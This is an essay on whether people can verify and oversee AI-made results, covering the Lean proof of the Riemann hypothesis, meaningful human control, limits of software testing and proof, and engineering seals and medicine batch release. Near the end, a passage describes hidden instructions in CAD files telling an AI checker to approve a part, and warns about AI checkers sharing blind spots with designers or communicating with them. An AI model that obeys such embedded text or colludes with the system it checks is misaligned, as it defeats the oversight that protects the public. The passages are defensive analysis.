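Mathematics gives the clearest cases, because a checker can settle whether a result is correct without settling whether anyone understands it. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest.

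No one could check all those cases by hand, and mathematicians argued over whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the proof won acceptance partly because people had devised its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. So in 1977 Appel and Haken could explain why the argument as a whole worked and what the computer had done at each step. The only part they could not check by hand was the bulk of the cases, which were all much alike.

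The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with much less explanation. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from a known and harmless set, have real part 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a reader would need about 590 days to read it all.

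Within a day, others had established that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems relied on only the three standard axioms. One independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

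For this to work, people did have to understand the statement being proved. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes some sentence, but it can't check whether that sentence is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities used a version that number theorists had already examined, taken from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version exactly.

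After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof started from a human idea, because Alpöge chose the line of attack, but by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He published no paper explaining the argument. The written version is 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), which reports that Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke.

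Readers still made progress quickly. An online guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and three main steps. The first step takes a sum over the primes up to a number *x*, adjusted to remove its expected growth, and shows that certain positive combinations of such sums stay below *x*^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. This bound holds throughout intervals from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of *Y*. The second step uses the bound to rule out any zero to the right of Riemann's line. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs every zero on the right with one on the left, so there are no zeros on the left either.

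The guide describes the second and third steps as well understood. The difficulty is all in establishing the ceiling. The proof does this with chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each chain has about √*x* lifts, or about a thousand when *x* is a million.

Alpöge had correctly guessed that most of his proof was unnecessary. By 25 November a version with 76,000 lines was online, less than half a percent of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both versions with his own computer checks. Someone could read the shorter version in a few days, but it is still code, and following each line would not by itself reveal the main ideas. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk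 on the proof.

The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single estimate about primes. The paper builds on Rubinstein's exposition and on a simplification by another mathematician, Sernau, and it openly leaves part of the estimate underived. So twelve days after the release, people could explain in a few pages why such an estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but there still seems to have been no comparably short explanation of why the estimate holds.

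### What mathematicians ask of a proof

Half a year before Alpöge's release, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) set out what a group of mathematicians and scholars of mathematics expected of work done with AI. It describes a proof as both giving the highest degree of certainty and conveying why the conclusion is true. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

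The declaration warns that automated methods can produce convincing but wrong arguments. It extends the warning to formal proofs, where what the computer has checked may differ from what people take it to mean. It also warns that mathematicians could permanently lose a broader understanding of their field. Among other remedies, it suggests that professional organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any result obtained by machine, with formal verification where appropriate.

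The Riemann proof met the second of these requirements about as well as anything could, but it did not meet the first on the day of its release. Whether that was a failing depends on how one sees the alternative, which was for Alpöge to hold the proof back until he could explain it. The simplified version, the guide and Holtz's paper would then all have come later. A description requirement probably makes more sense as a condition for journal publication than for release.

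Explaining such results could become a larger part of the profession. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less weight to being first with a proof and more to "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. Tao hopes a result will eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof".

### Relying on experts, instruments and models

Most people who use the four-colour theorem have never followed its proof. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it is normal even for experts to rely on others in this way, citing a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If scientists already accept results they can't check themselves, accepting such results from a machine is not obviously worse.

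Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks that relying on an opaque neural network differs from relying on a colleague's opaque work. Most philosophers of the subject hold that scientists who depend on such work need to trust the colleagues who did it, and that one can only trust somebody who can answer for what they did. A physicist who fakes a measurement, for example, can lose their career. If a neural network is opaque in an essential way, nobody can answer for everything that went into its output.

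Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that an opaque system such as AlphaFold2 has to be reliable for people to rely on it, but they don't need to trust it. Researchers must have shown by experiment that the program is reliable for the purpose at hand, and those researchers must deserve trust. A person is still accountable, but for how the program was tested.

This seems right as far as knowledge goes. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It describes three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that a bare prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It accepts the first two and rejects the third. If that is correct, a community can know a great deal that none of its members can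 explain.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and base their reply on understanding. When a scientist relies on a human expert, somebody understands the work, and others can question that person and learn from them. When researchers stopped doing their own statistics by hand, the knowledge of how to do it passed to the people who wrote the software. But an AI system can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. It can also take over the checking that would otherwise have helped people notice mistakes.

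The history does not fit this reply neatly. Heidari and Mohseni themselves mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and still use lithium that way. No expert had the missing explanation in either case. Doctors could use the drugs because trials and long experience showed their effects, which is close to Ortmann's position.

The two sides differ most over what happens outside tested conditions. Ortmann asks for reliability in a given context, but a user may not notice that the context has changed. Thompson's circuit was reliable on one part of one chip. Someone who had understood it could have said in advance that moving it might cause trouble, but people with only the test results had to move it to find out. How far better checks could make up for a lack of understanding is a question about oversight. The quantity of unexplained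 results does look new. Anaesthesia and lithium were exceptions in a body of medicine that doctors could mostly explain, but machines may soon produce unexplained results faster than people can explain the old ones.

### Labels for results that nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists keep track of the gap between verifying a finding and understanding it. They call a finding verified if somebody has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. They call it understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper that reports a result found by AI would state whether any human can explain why it holds. People could use a verified finding before anyone understands it, as doctors do with lithium.

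Under a second rule, a paper that relies on a result nobody understands has to say so. Otherwise later papers may cite that paper, and others may cite them, until readers can no longer see that the original result was never understood. Heidari and Mohseni also want funders to pay for explaining verified results, starting with those whose failure would do serious harm or that many other findings depend on.

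Number theorists have long had a similar habit. For decades they published theorems that began "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" or assumed its generalised form. For example, a test for prime numbers based on work by Gary Miller in 1976 is certain to be both fast and correct if the generalised hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers the version that the test needs, so mathematicians can drop the condition. Under the dependence rule, they would replace it with a note that the guarantee rests on a proof that people had verified but did not yet understand. Readers would no longer need a warning that the theorem might be false, but they would need to know that they might find nobody who could help them adapt the argument.

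Labels of this kind should be easier to enforce than rules about how researchers use AI. A reviewer can ask an author to explain a result and notice a poor answer, but no one can see whether a scientist formed an opinion before asking a model. In her paper with Mohseni, Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the central definition and the two-part test, and that she adopted it with minor changes. By the paper's own standard, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can defend the wording without Claude's help.

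The harder problem is that understanding comes in degrees, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge, but the label has only two values. "Any human" is also a weak standard, since a single specialist who can explain the result is enough to meet it, and that specialist may retire. Whether a result counts as understood can also change within days. On 20 November the Riemann proof was clearly verified and not understood. By 2 December people could explain its last two steps well and the first much less well, so a journal that had printed either label would have needed to qualify it.

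## Whether people can oversee what they do not understand

If small, trustworthy programs had checked every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could use the result before anyone could explain the proof. Overseeing a chip, a medicine or an engine part takes more than one such check, because somebody has to notice when the product, or the process that makes it, is going wrong while there is still time to act. It is much less clear that people can do this when they do not understand how the product works.

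### What control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control, but engineers had no detailed account of what to build. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered an account that also covers civilian machines such as self-driving cars. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

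Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. Good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A design program can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it produces a bracket that survives vibration only because the static loads required thick arms. If the program later finds a thinner shape that bears the same loads, it will switch to that shape even if vibration would break it, because nothing in its task represents the engineers' concern about vibration.

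The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. In the paper's military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. A factory could easily have the same problem if a model's developer knows that it fails to account for tolerances but the engineer who accepts its drawings does not know this.

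Control in this sense does not require a person to approve every action, and someone who approves actions by pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not in control, because they decide nothing. People can also gain control by simplifying the machine's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lane if they cope badly with cyclists. The concept is popular but unsettled. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a literature review, found tracing in 17 of the publications it covered and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

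Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give an account that is easier to apply to a particular job. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and say the overseer needs four things. The first is causal power, meaning that the overseer's actions can change the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see that a risk is coming and which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, which people lose if they are exhausted or if the job is so dull that their attention drifts. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

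By this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, and effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Someone whose stop button isn't connected to anything lacks causal power, and so cannot oversee effectively. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that people sense this. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how people felt about their role, so it is not evidence that a meaningful choice would have prevented more crashes.

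Opaque products threaten the condition of epistemic access. As Sterz and colleagues define this condition, overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague can hit the stop button without knowing anything about the robot's software. But a flawed chip layout looks much like a good one, so people can stop it in time only if they have some other way to recognise the flaw.

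### The argument that oversight must fail

A sceptic can argue that people will increasingly have no such way:

1. To oversee a process, people must be able to tell its good outputs from its bad ones.
2. To tell them apart, people must understand the outputs.
3. People increasingly do not understand what AI systems produce.
4. Therefore people are increasingly unable to oversee AI systems.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Thompson's circuit, the random-looking radio chips and the Riemann proof give some support to the claim that people understand less and less, although many machine-made designs are as readable as human ones. Some engineers defend the premise that people must understand a design to judge it. Göpfert and colleagues hold that if the people responsible for a design cannot understand it well enough, they cannot sufficiently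 determine whether it is safe.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised a related concern about timing in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought people could probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but worried that they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism no longer helped. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to stop the car. He concluded that people's understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance to prevent disasters.

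Wiener's best evidence was an IBM checkers program that learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener also pointed out that an off-switch is not enough unless people learn in time that they should use it. Patients with a disease called locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but can't stand, because their limbs send back no information about their position. Likewise, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can stop it at any time, but may go bankrupt over unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. So when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, Wiener wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

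Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the part of the reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He kept to this view for two decades. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and objected to people blaming the computer for human failings.

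Samuel's reply is a good argument against the idea that a machine has a will of its own, but most of Wiener's case does not depend on that idea. Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel specified every rule in his program and still could not foresee how it would play after 20 hours. His description also fits current AI systems less well, because their developers specify how a neural network will learn, and training then produces the rules. Samuel was right that people chose the goal and can answer for it, which is roughly what the tracing condition requires.

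Wiener's argument also has a gap, at least for design, because a chip layout stays in its file until somebody releases it, whereas a car keeps moving while the driver thinks. A company can spend six months checking a processor that an agent designed in 12 hours, if it is willing to wait. Speed therefore threatens oversight more directly when machines are in operation. In design, the pressure comes from volume and from competitors who wait less. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about scale, that putting a person into the process does not guarantee that they can supervise systems that far exceed human pace and capacity.

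### Catching faults without an explanation

Simulation, testing and formal proof all let people find faults in a design that nobody can explain, so the sceptic's weakest premise is that people must understand an output to judge it. GE's judges, for example, could reject a bracket because its peak stress was too high, regardless of the designer's reasoning.

Testing can even establish whether a small piece of software works correctly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) considers a function, of a kind found in many devices, that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. It has 2^27, or about 134 million, possible inputs. A simple test setup ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a modest 32-core computer could try every input in under four hours. If the function keeps no memory of earlier inputs and the testers have a reliable source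 of right answers, they can learn whether every output is correct without understanding the code.

Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as the software grows. With two more 8-bit numbers as input, the same computer would need about 27 years. For anything larger, testers have to try a sample of the inputs and draw a statistical conclusion.

### How much testing is enough

If a product fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians set an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the *p* that would make such a clean record unlikely, say with a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the product fails, on average,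 at most once in 1,000 trials.

For many products that is good enough. But developers of some safety-critical systems have had to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours, which Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall as the trigger for their research on the subject. If each hour of operation counts as one trial, the required testing looks like this:

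| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed for 95 percent confidence | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | About 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 340,000 years |

Running 10,000 units side by side would shorten the last figure to 34 years. Customers might use a successful product for that many hours in total, but only long after its release. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which Butler and Finelli wrote for NASA, examines the usual ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this also requires excessive testing. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that there are scientific grounds for claiming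 only relatively modest levels of reliability.

Even the modest claims hold only if the tests resemble real use and the product stays the same. Testers learn little about how a product will perform in a storm from 3,000 hours in calm weather. Strictly speaking, they must restart the count of hours whenever someone changes the software, which is a problem if an AI agent improves the firmware every week.

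If GE's team had pulled one bracket once and it had held, the formula would have allowed a failure rate of up to 95 percent. Engineers reasonably conclude much more from a single load test because they know how titanium behaves. A bracket that bears 9,500 pounds with little strain will also bear 9,000, and another one printed from the same alloy will be about as strong. Short tests of physical parts are convincing largely because people understand the parts. Engineers can't extrapolate this way with software, since a program can handle 9,500 correctly and crash at 9,501.

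Safety engineers have a partial answer for software too. They can try to justify confidence that a program has no serious faults at all, rather than relying on tests alone to show that failures are rare. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes experiments to check a theory of this kind. If *c* is the probability that the program has no such faults, and a faulty program would fail with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without failure is *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*, which never falls below *c*, however large *n* becomes. A program that is 99 percent likely to be fault-free therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of lasting its whole working life without a serious failure, and a period without failures raises the confidence further.

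The difficulty is justifying a value for the confidence *c*. In aviation, this confidence comes from how people develop the software. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and people meet many of them by reviewing requirements, design and code, so much of *c* depends on somebody having understood the program. If an agent wrote code that nobody can follow, engineers would need a different basis for *c*, and formal proof is the obvious candidate.

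### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof covers every case at once. Suppose an AI system writes a proof that programs built from a certain library of ready-made code cannot crash with a memory error, and a trusted checking program accepts the proof.

Machine-checked proofs count strongly against the claim that judging requires understanding. A user can rely on such a proof without knowing how the software works or how the AI system found the proof. If AI systems can write these proofs cheaply, people could afford them for far more software, which could make some oversight easier.

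However, each proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The proof about the library might hold only if the program does one thing at a time and its inputs stay below a set size. A larger input or two tasks running at once could still cause a crash. The proof also doesn't show that the library computes the right answer. A program that always returned zero could pass the same check, as long as it never misused memory.

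Engineers can narrow this specification gap by proving more properties, but they cannot prove that their list of properties is complete. The Riemann hypothesis is one short statement, and number theorists had more than a century to agree on it. A jet engine's specification would have to cover bird strikes, ice, worn bearings and mechanics lifting the engine by the wrong bracket. Someone has to think of these things, which takes knowledge of engines and airports more than of the design itself.

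When an older design serves as the specification, as with AMD's circuits, a correct proof of equivalence guarantees that the new circuit contains any mistake in the original.

### Eight principles for machine-made designs

A company needs more than tests and proofs, because time limits how much it can test and a proof covers only what has been specified. Göpfert and colleagues propose eight principles for developing products with AI. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to GE's bracket.

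| Principle | What it requires | What it could mean for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People control the overall process | GE decides whether the search for a lighter shape continues |
| Human accountability | People supervise and answer for it | A head of unit cannot blame the software for a bad part |
| Explainable design | Those responsible understand the result well enough to judge its safety | An engineer can say which arm carries which load |
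| Tested design | Thorough tests check and extend that understanding | The team pulls printed brackets until they bend |
| Constrained design | Narrow tasks and goals, with checks that the design complies | Software rejects any shape outside the permitted outline |
| Sandboxed systems | Separate design stages, with limits on what passes between them | The design program cannot change the loads in the simulation |
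| Alignment | The system follows human intentions and asks when in doubt | It asks whether the bracket will vibrate |
| Holistic design | People judge the product in its wider setting | Someone asks the mechanics how they use it |

Designs need both explanation and testing because each covers a weakness of the other. People who believe they understand a part can be wrong, as GE found when a bracket that had passed simulation failed on the test rig. But test results without a theory apply only to the conditions tested. An engineer who knows why a bracket holds can work out which untested load is most likely to break it, and test that one next.

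Göpfert and colleagues also expect that if people come to understand technology less, testing will become more important as a way to compensate. That is probably enough for a rain jacket, but not for a flight-control program, which would need hundreds of thousands of years of testing to make up for the missing understanding. Explainable design is therefore close to indispensable where the required failure rate is extremely low and no proof covers everything the design must do.

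Designers can plan from the start to make a product easier to judge. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can formally verify a life-critical computer system only if it was designed to be verified. They also want the system to have few interacting components, whose failures affect one another in ways simple enough to model. A company could tell an AI designer to follow the same principles, much as Krenn's group had its program remove every unnecessary line from an experiment.

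Requiring an explanation may rule out some of the best designs. Göpfert and colleagues advise particular care with features that do not contribute to the stated goal, since they may have a harmful second function. A reviewer following that advice would have questioned the cells in Thompson's circuit that had no wired path to the output, and rightly so, because they tied the circuit to one spot on one chip. But the same advice would also delay Sengupta's radio chips, which work better than conventional ones even though hardly any patch of metal in them has a function that anyone can name. How much performance to give up for an explanation depends on what happens if the chip fails. The sacrifice might be justified for an aircraft's radio, but hardly for a phone if the only result is a dropped call.

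Keeping task setting, design and validation separate also means that an AI system must not approve designs it generated. Göpfert and colleagues add that a design could carry hidden messages. An AI system that reads a CAD file might take a component's name, or text engraved on its surface, as an instruction to approve the part. Their proposals come from reasoning about the risks, and they call for empirical research to support or refute them.

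### When one AI system checks another

Companies that receive thousands of designs from one AI system will want a second system to check them. Suppose the designer makes a dangerous mistake in one design out of 1,000, and the checker misses one mistake out of 1,000. If the two err independently, one design in a million will be dangerous and pass the check. But if both tend to be wrong about the same things, the checker might miss one in ten of the designer's mistakes. Then one design in 10,000 will be dangerous and pass, which is a hundred times as many.

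Engineers met this problem long before AI. To make critical software more reliable, they had separate teams write versions of the same program and took the majority result, so that a faulty version would be outvoted. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that matter, because showing that two programs almost never fail together takes about as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

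A checker is independent of a designer, for a given kind of mistake, if it is no more likely to miss that mistake when this designer makes it than when another designer does. Two language models from rival companies may not be independent in this sense, because they have probably learned from much of the same text and could share a misconception about how titanium fatigues. If both work from the same list of four static loads, both will overlook vibration, however different they are inside.

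Design Conductor's checks on VerCore varied widely in quality by this standard. In the subagent's review of the multiplier, which Krishna and colleagues reproduce in part, one part of the system checked another, and both may well have had the same blind spots. The comparison with Spike was much better but still only partly independent, because an error in the agent's own test setup could have hidden a difference.

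Checks are usually most independent when they use a different method from the designer's. A proof kernel, a stress simulation or a pull test is unlikely to repeat a language model's misconceptions. If a company uses one model to check another, it can plant known faults and count how many the checker misses. If the checker finds all of 300 planted faults, the 3/*n* rule puts its miss rate below about 1 percent. This estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones, which people have already thought of, and only if the designer cannot communicate with the checker.

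Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI system's past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in a new field, or show that the system pursues the goals people want. Confirming either requires a check that does not rely wholly on the systems being examined. A series of AI checkers therefore has to end in something people can trust on other grounds, such as a physical measurement, a kernel small enough for experts to read, or a person who understands the work.

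### Which products people can oversee without understanding them

People can judge some products without understanding how they work. This is clearest when a product has a complete specification and there is a way to check all of it, as with small embedded functions, rewritten circuits and formal proofs. People still need to understand the specification and have good reason to trust the checker, but they do not need to understand how the product meets the specification.

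The claim is also wrong where failures do little harm and show up quickly. A laboratory can test a hundred machine-designed proteins for binding and throw most of them away, and a phone maker can measure a strange-looking antenna over its whole frequency range. Neither needs a failure rate near one in a billion. For products that are easy to withdraw, people do not even need to tell good outputs from bad in advance. It is enough to limit the first release, watch for harm and be able to recall the product.

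Trials can show that a drug is effective and reveal its common side effects even if nobody knows how it works. But if 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular reaction, that reaction could still occur in one patient out of 1,000, and a year-long trial can't detect harm that takes ten years to appear. For rare and late effects, doctors and regulators depend partly on knowing what the drug does in the body.

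To judge a bracket or most other mechanical parts, an engineer does need to understand the part, since a handful of load tests would mean little otherwise. The sceptic's argument still fails here, but for a different reason: an engineer can understand such a part just as well when a machine has drawn it.

The argument is strongest for large systems, such as the control software of an aircraft or a power station, that must almost never fail and that operate in surroundings nobody can fully specify. Tests cannot show that these systems fail rarely enough, and proofs can establish only part of what is needed. If people also stop understanding the software, every premise of the argument holds and they can no longer oversee it. They can prevent that by refusing to put into service any such system that its engineers cannot explain, even if it has outperformed the alternatives in every test so far.

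## What a human signature requires today in design and manufacturing

Somebody must have the power to refuse an unexplained system to keep it out of service, and in most industries people refuse by withholding a signature. How much the signer has to know varies a great deal. A manager can sign the papers for an electric kettle without ever having looked inside one, but an engineer who seals the drawings of a footbridge has to understand the bridge.

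### Four things a signature can do

A signature can record that someone checked the work. When a checker's name goes into the title block of a drawing, later readers know who reviewed it and whom to ask. The entry records a past review, so it is false if the checker never looked at the drawing.

A signature can also grant permission. A workshop starts cutting metal only after the head of unit approves. The permission takes effect even if the person who signed did not read the document.

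Someone who certifies compliance tells outsiders, such as a regulator or a customer, that the product meets specific requirements. Even a careful certifier can be wrong, because the evidence may be incomplete.

Accepting liability means agreeing to be held responsible for harm, which requires no technical knowledge. Insurers routinely accept liability for products they could not design.

One signature often serves several of these purposes, and people can confuse them. Lifecycle Insights' *Generative Design and Engineering Ethics*, a short commentary from an engineering research firm, describes how an engineer used to sign the drawing, and anyone who had trouble with the part went to that engineer. Companies now rely more on meetings at which the whole engineering organisation comments on a design. Such a meeting may well find more errors than one person would, but each person who comments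 may believe that somebody else has taken responsibility for the design. Göpfert and colleagues expect AI design agents to make this worse, because their errors are harder to trace to anything a user did.

An AI system can record checks, and software can already let a design proceed once it passes its tests. But an AI system cannot accept liability, because it owns nothing a court could award to an injured person and holds no licence a board could revoke. A person or company must therefore accept liability, and each trade has its own rules about what the signer must know before signing.

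### The engineer's seal

US states license engineers to protect the public. A licensed professional engineer marks final drawings with a seal, which carries their name and licence number, and building officials generally require it before they will issue a permit for a substantial structure. The engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors describes what this takes:

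1. The engineer knows the project's scope, needs and limits, and can answer questions about the engineering decisions.
2. They review the work while it is in progress as well as at the end, with authority to change or reject it.
3. They keep calculations, drawings and other records that show they did so.
4. They seal the final documents and accept full responsibility for the work, however much of it an AI system did.

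An engineer who only reviews finished plans on the last day, however carefully, probably does not meet this standard. *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, from PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, lists improper use of the seal among the most frequent violations in that state. Engineers had sealed documents they neither prepared nor directly supervised, sometimes under pressure from an employer or client. A board can fine such an engineer or take away the licence, and an injured person can sue for negligence.

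A requirement to review work in progress is hard to meet when an AI agent does the work. Design Conductor designed a whole processor without human intervention. If an agent designed a car park that way, the engineer would see only the inputs and the finished design. To stay in responsible charge under North Carolina's wording, the engineer would presumably have to make the agent stop at intermediate stages, such as after it chooses the structural system and before it sizes the beams.

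Licensing boards mostly treat AI as another tool. In 2025 NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, adopted a position statement telling engineers to check AI results independently before using them, to document methods, data and assumptions, and not to use AI for work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its engineers with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and added that the statement is not law in Idaho. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors permits AI software as long as licensees review its output and take responsibility for what they seal. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers asks in its guidance whether an engineer can truly review and approve something an algorithm produced, but doesn't answer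 that question. It says only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for the work.

North Carolina's board asks for more than the others. Its engineers must fully understand an AI system's results and be able to reproduce them without AI. How strict this is depends on what counts as a result. Suppose an AI system proposes an oddly shaped roof truss. If the result is the forces in the truss, the engineer can easily reproduce it with ordinary structural software. If the result is the shape itself, the engineer may be unable to reproduce it, because they would never have thought of it. The rule would then forbid any design better than the engineer could have drawn alone. The first reading is more sensible but still demanding. Someone who can answer questions about every engineering decision in the truss would come close to passing de Regt's test.

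Architects and engineers are still working out what a human signature requires. Building Enclosure reports that the US architects' boards insist that the architect stays in "responsible control" but plan to reassess what that involves. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) describes a working group that, in October 2026, was still asking engineering firms, insurers and lawyers about the risks.

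However, most states don't require a licence or seal from engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them. GE's engineers could therefore approve a jet engine bracket without a licence, although a consultant needs one to approve the beams of a small car park.

### Releasing a batch of medicine

In the EU, a medicine maker may not sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it. The EU's medicines directive requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person. This person normally has a degree requiring at least four years of study in pharmacy, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and at least two years of practical experience with a licensed manufacturer.

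Before a batch of medicine is released, production staff make it and record each step, and a laboratory tests samples. The Qualified Person then certifies that the company made and checked the batch in line with the law and with the marketing authorisation, the official approval that specifies how to make and test the medicine. The warehouse may treat the batch as stock for sale only after the Qualified Person has entered the certification in a register.

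A Qualified Person does not repeat the tests and has to rely on colleagues, contractors and the company's quality system. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) accepts this, but requires continuing assurance that the reliance is justified. The Qualified Person also doesn't need to know why the drug works, and can certify lithium tablets although nobody fully understands what lithium does in the brain.

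A Qualified Person has to understand the manufacturing process well enough to judge what goes wrong in it. If a mixing tank ran two degrees too warm for ten minutes, for example, somebody has to decide whether that could have damaged the active ingredient. A Qualified Person who neglects their duties faces disciplinary proceedings, and the authorities may suspend them as soon as the proceedings start.

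The EU has been trying since 2025 to settle where AI may take part in this work. It proposed a new Annex 22 to the manufacturing guide and consulted on a draft from July to October that year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains that the draft would have barred from critical applications any model that keeps changing in use or whose output involves chance, which ruled out language models. Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. Testing a model that may answer the same question in two ways gives a company much less assurance than a single test of a fixed model, which should behave the same way next month.

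GMP Publishing reports that many respondents to the consultation objected to banning a technology outright and wanted the rule to depend on how much harm a mistake could do in a particular use. The European Medicines Agency reconsidered the exclusion at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a draft. Scilife, a software vendor, notes that companies must follow the older Annex 11 on computerised systems until a final version takes effect. It also reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration devoted a section of a warning letter to a manufacturer's inappropriate use of AI.

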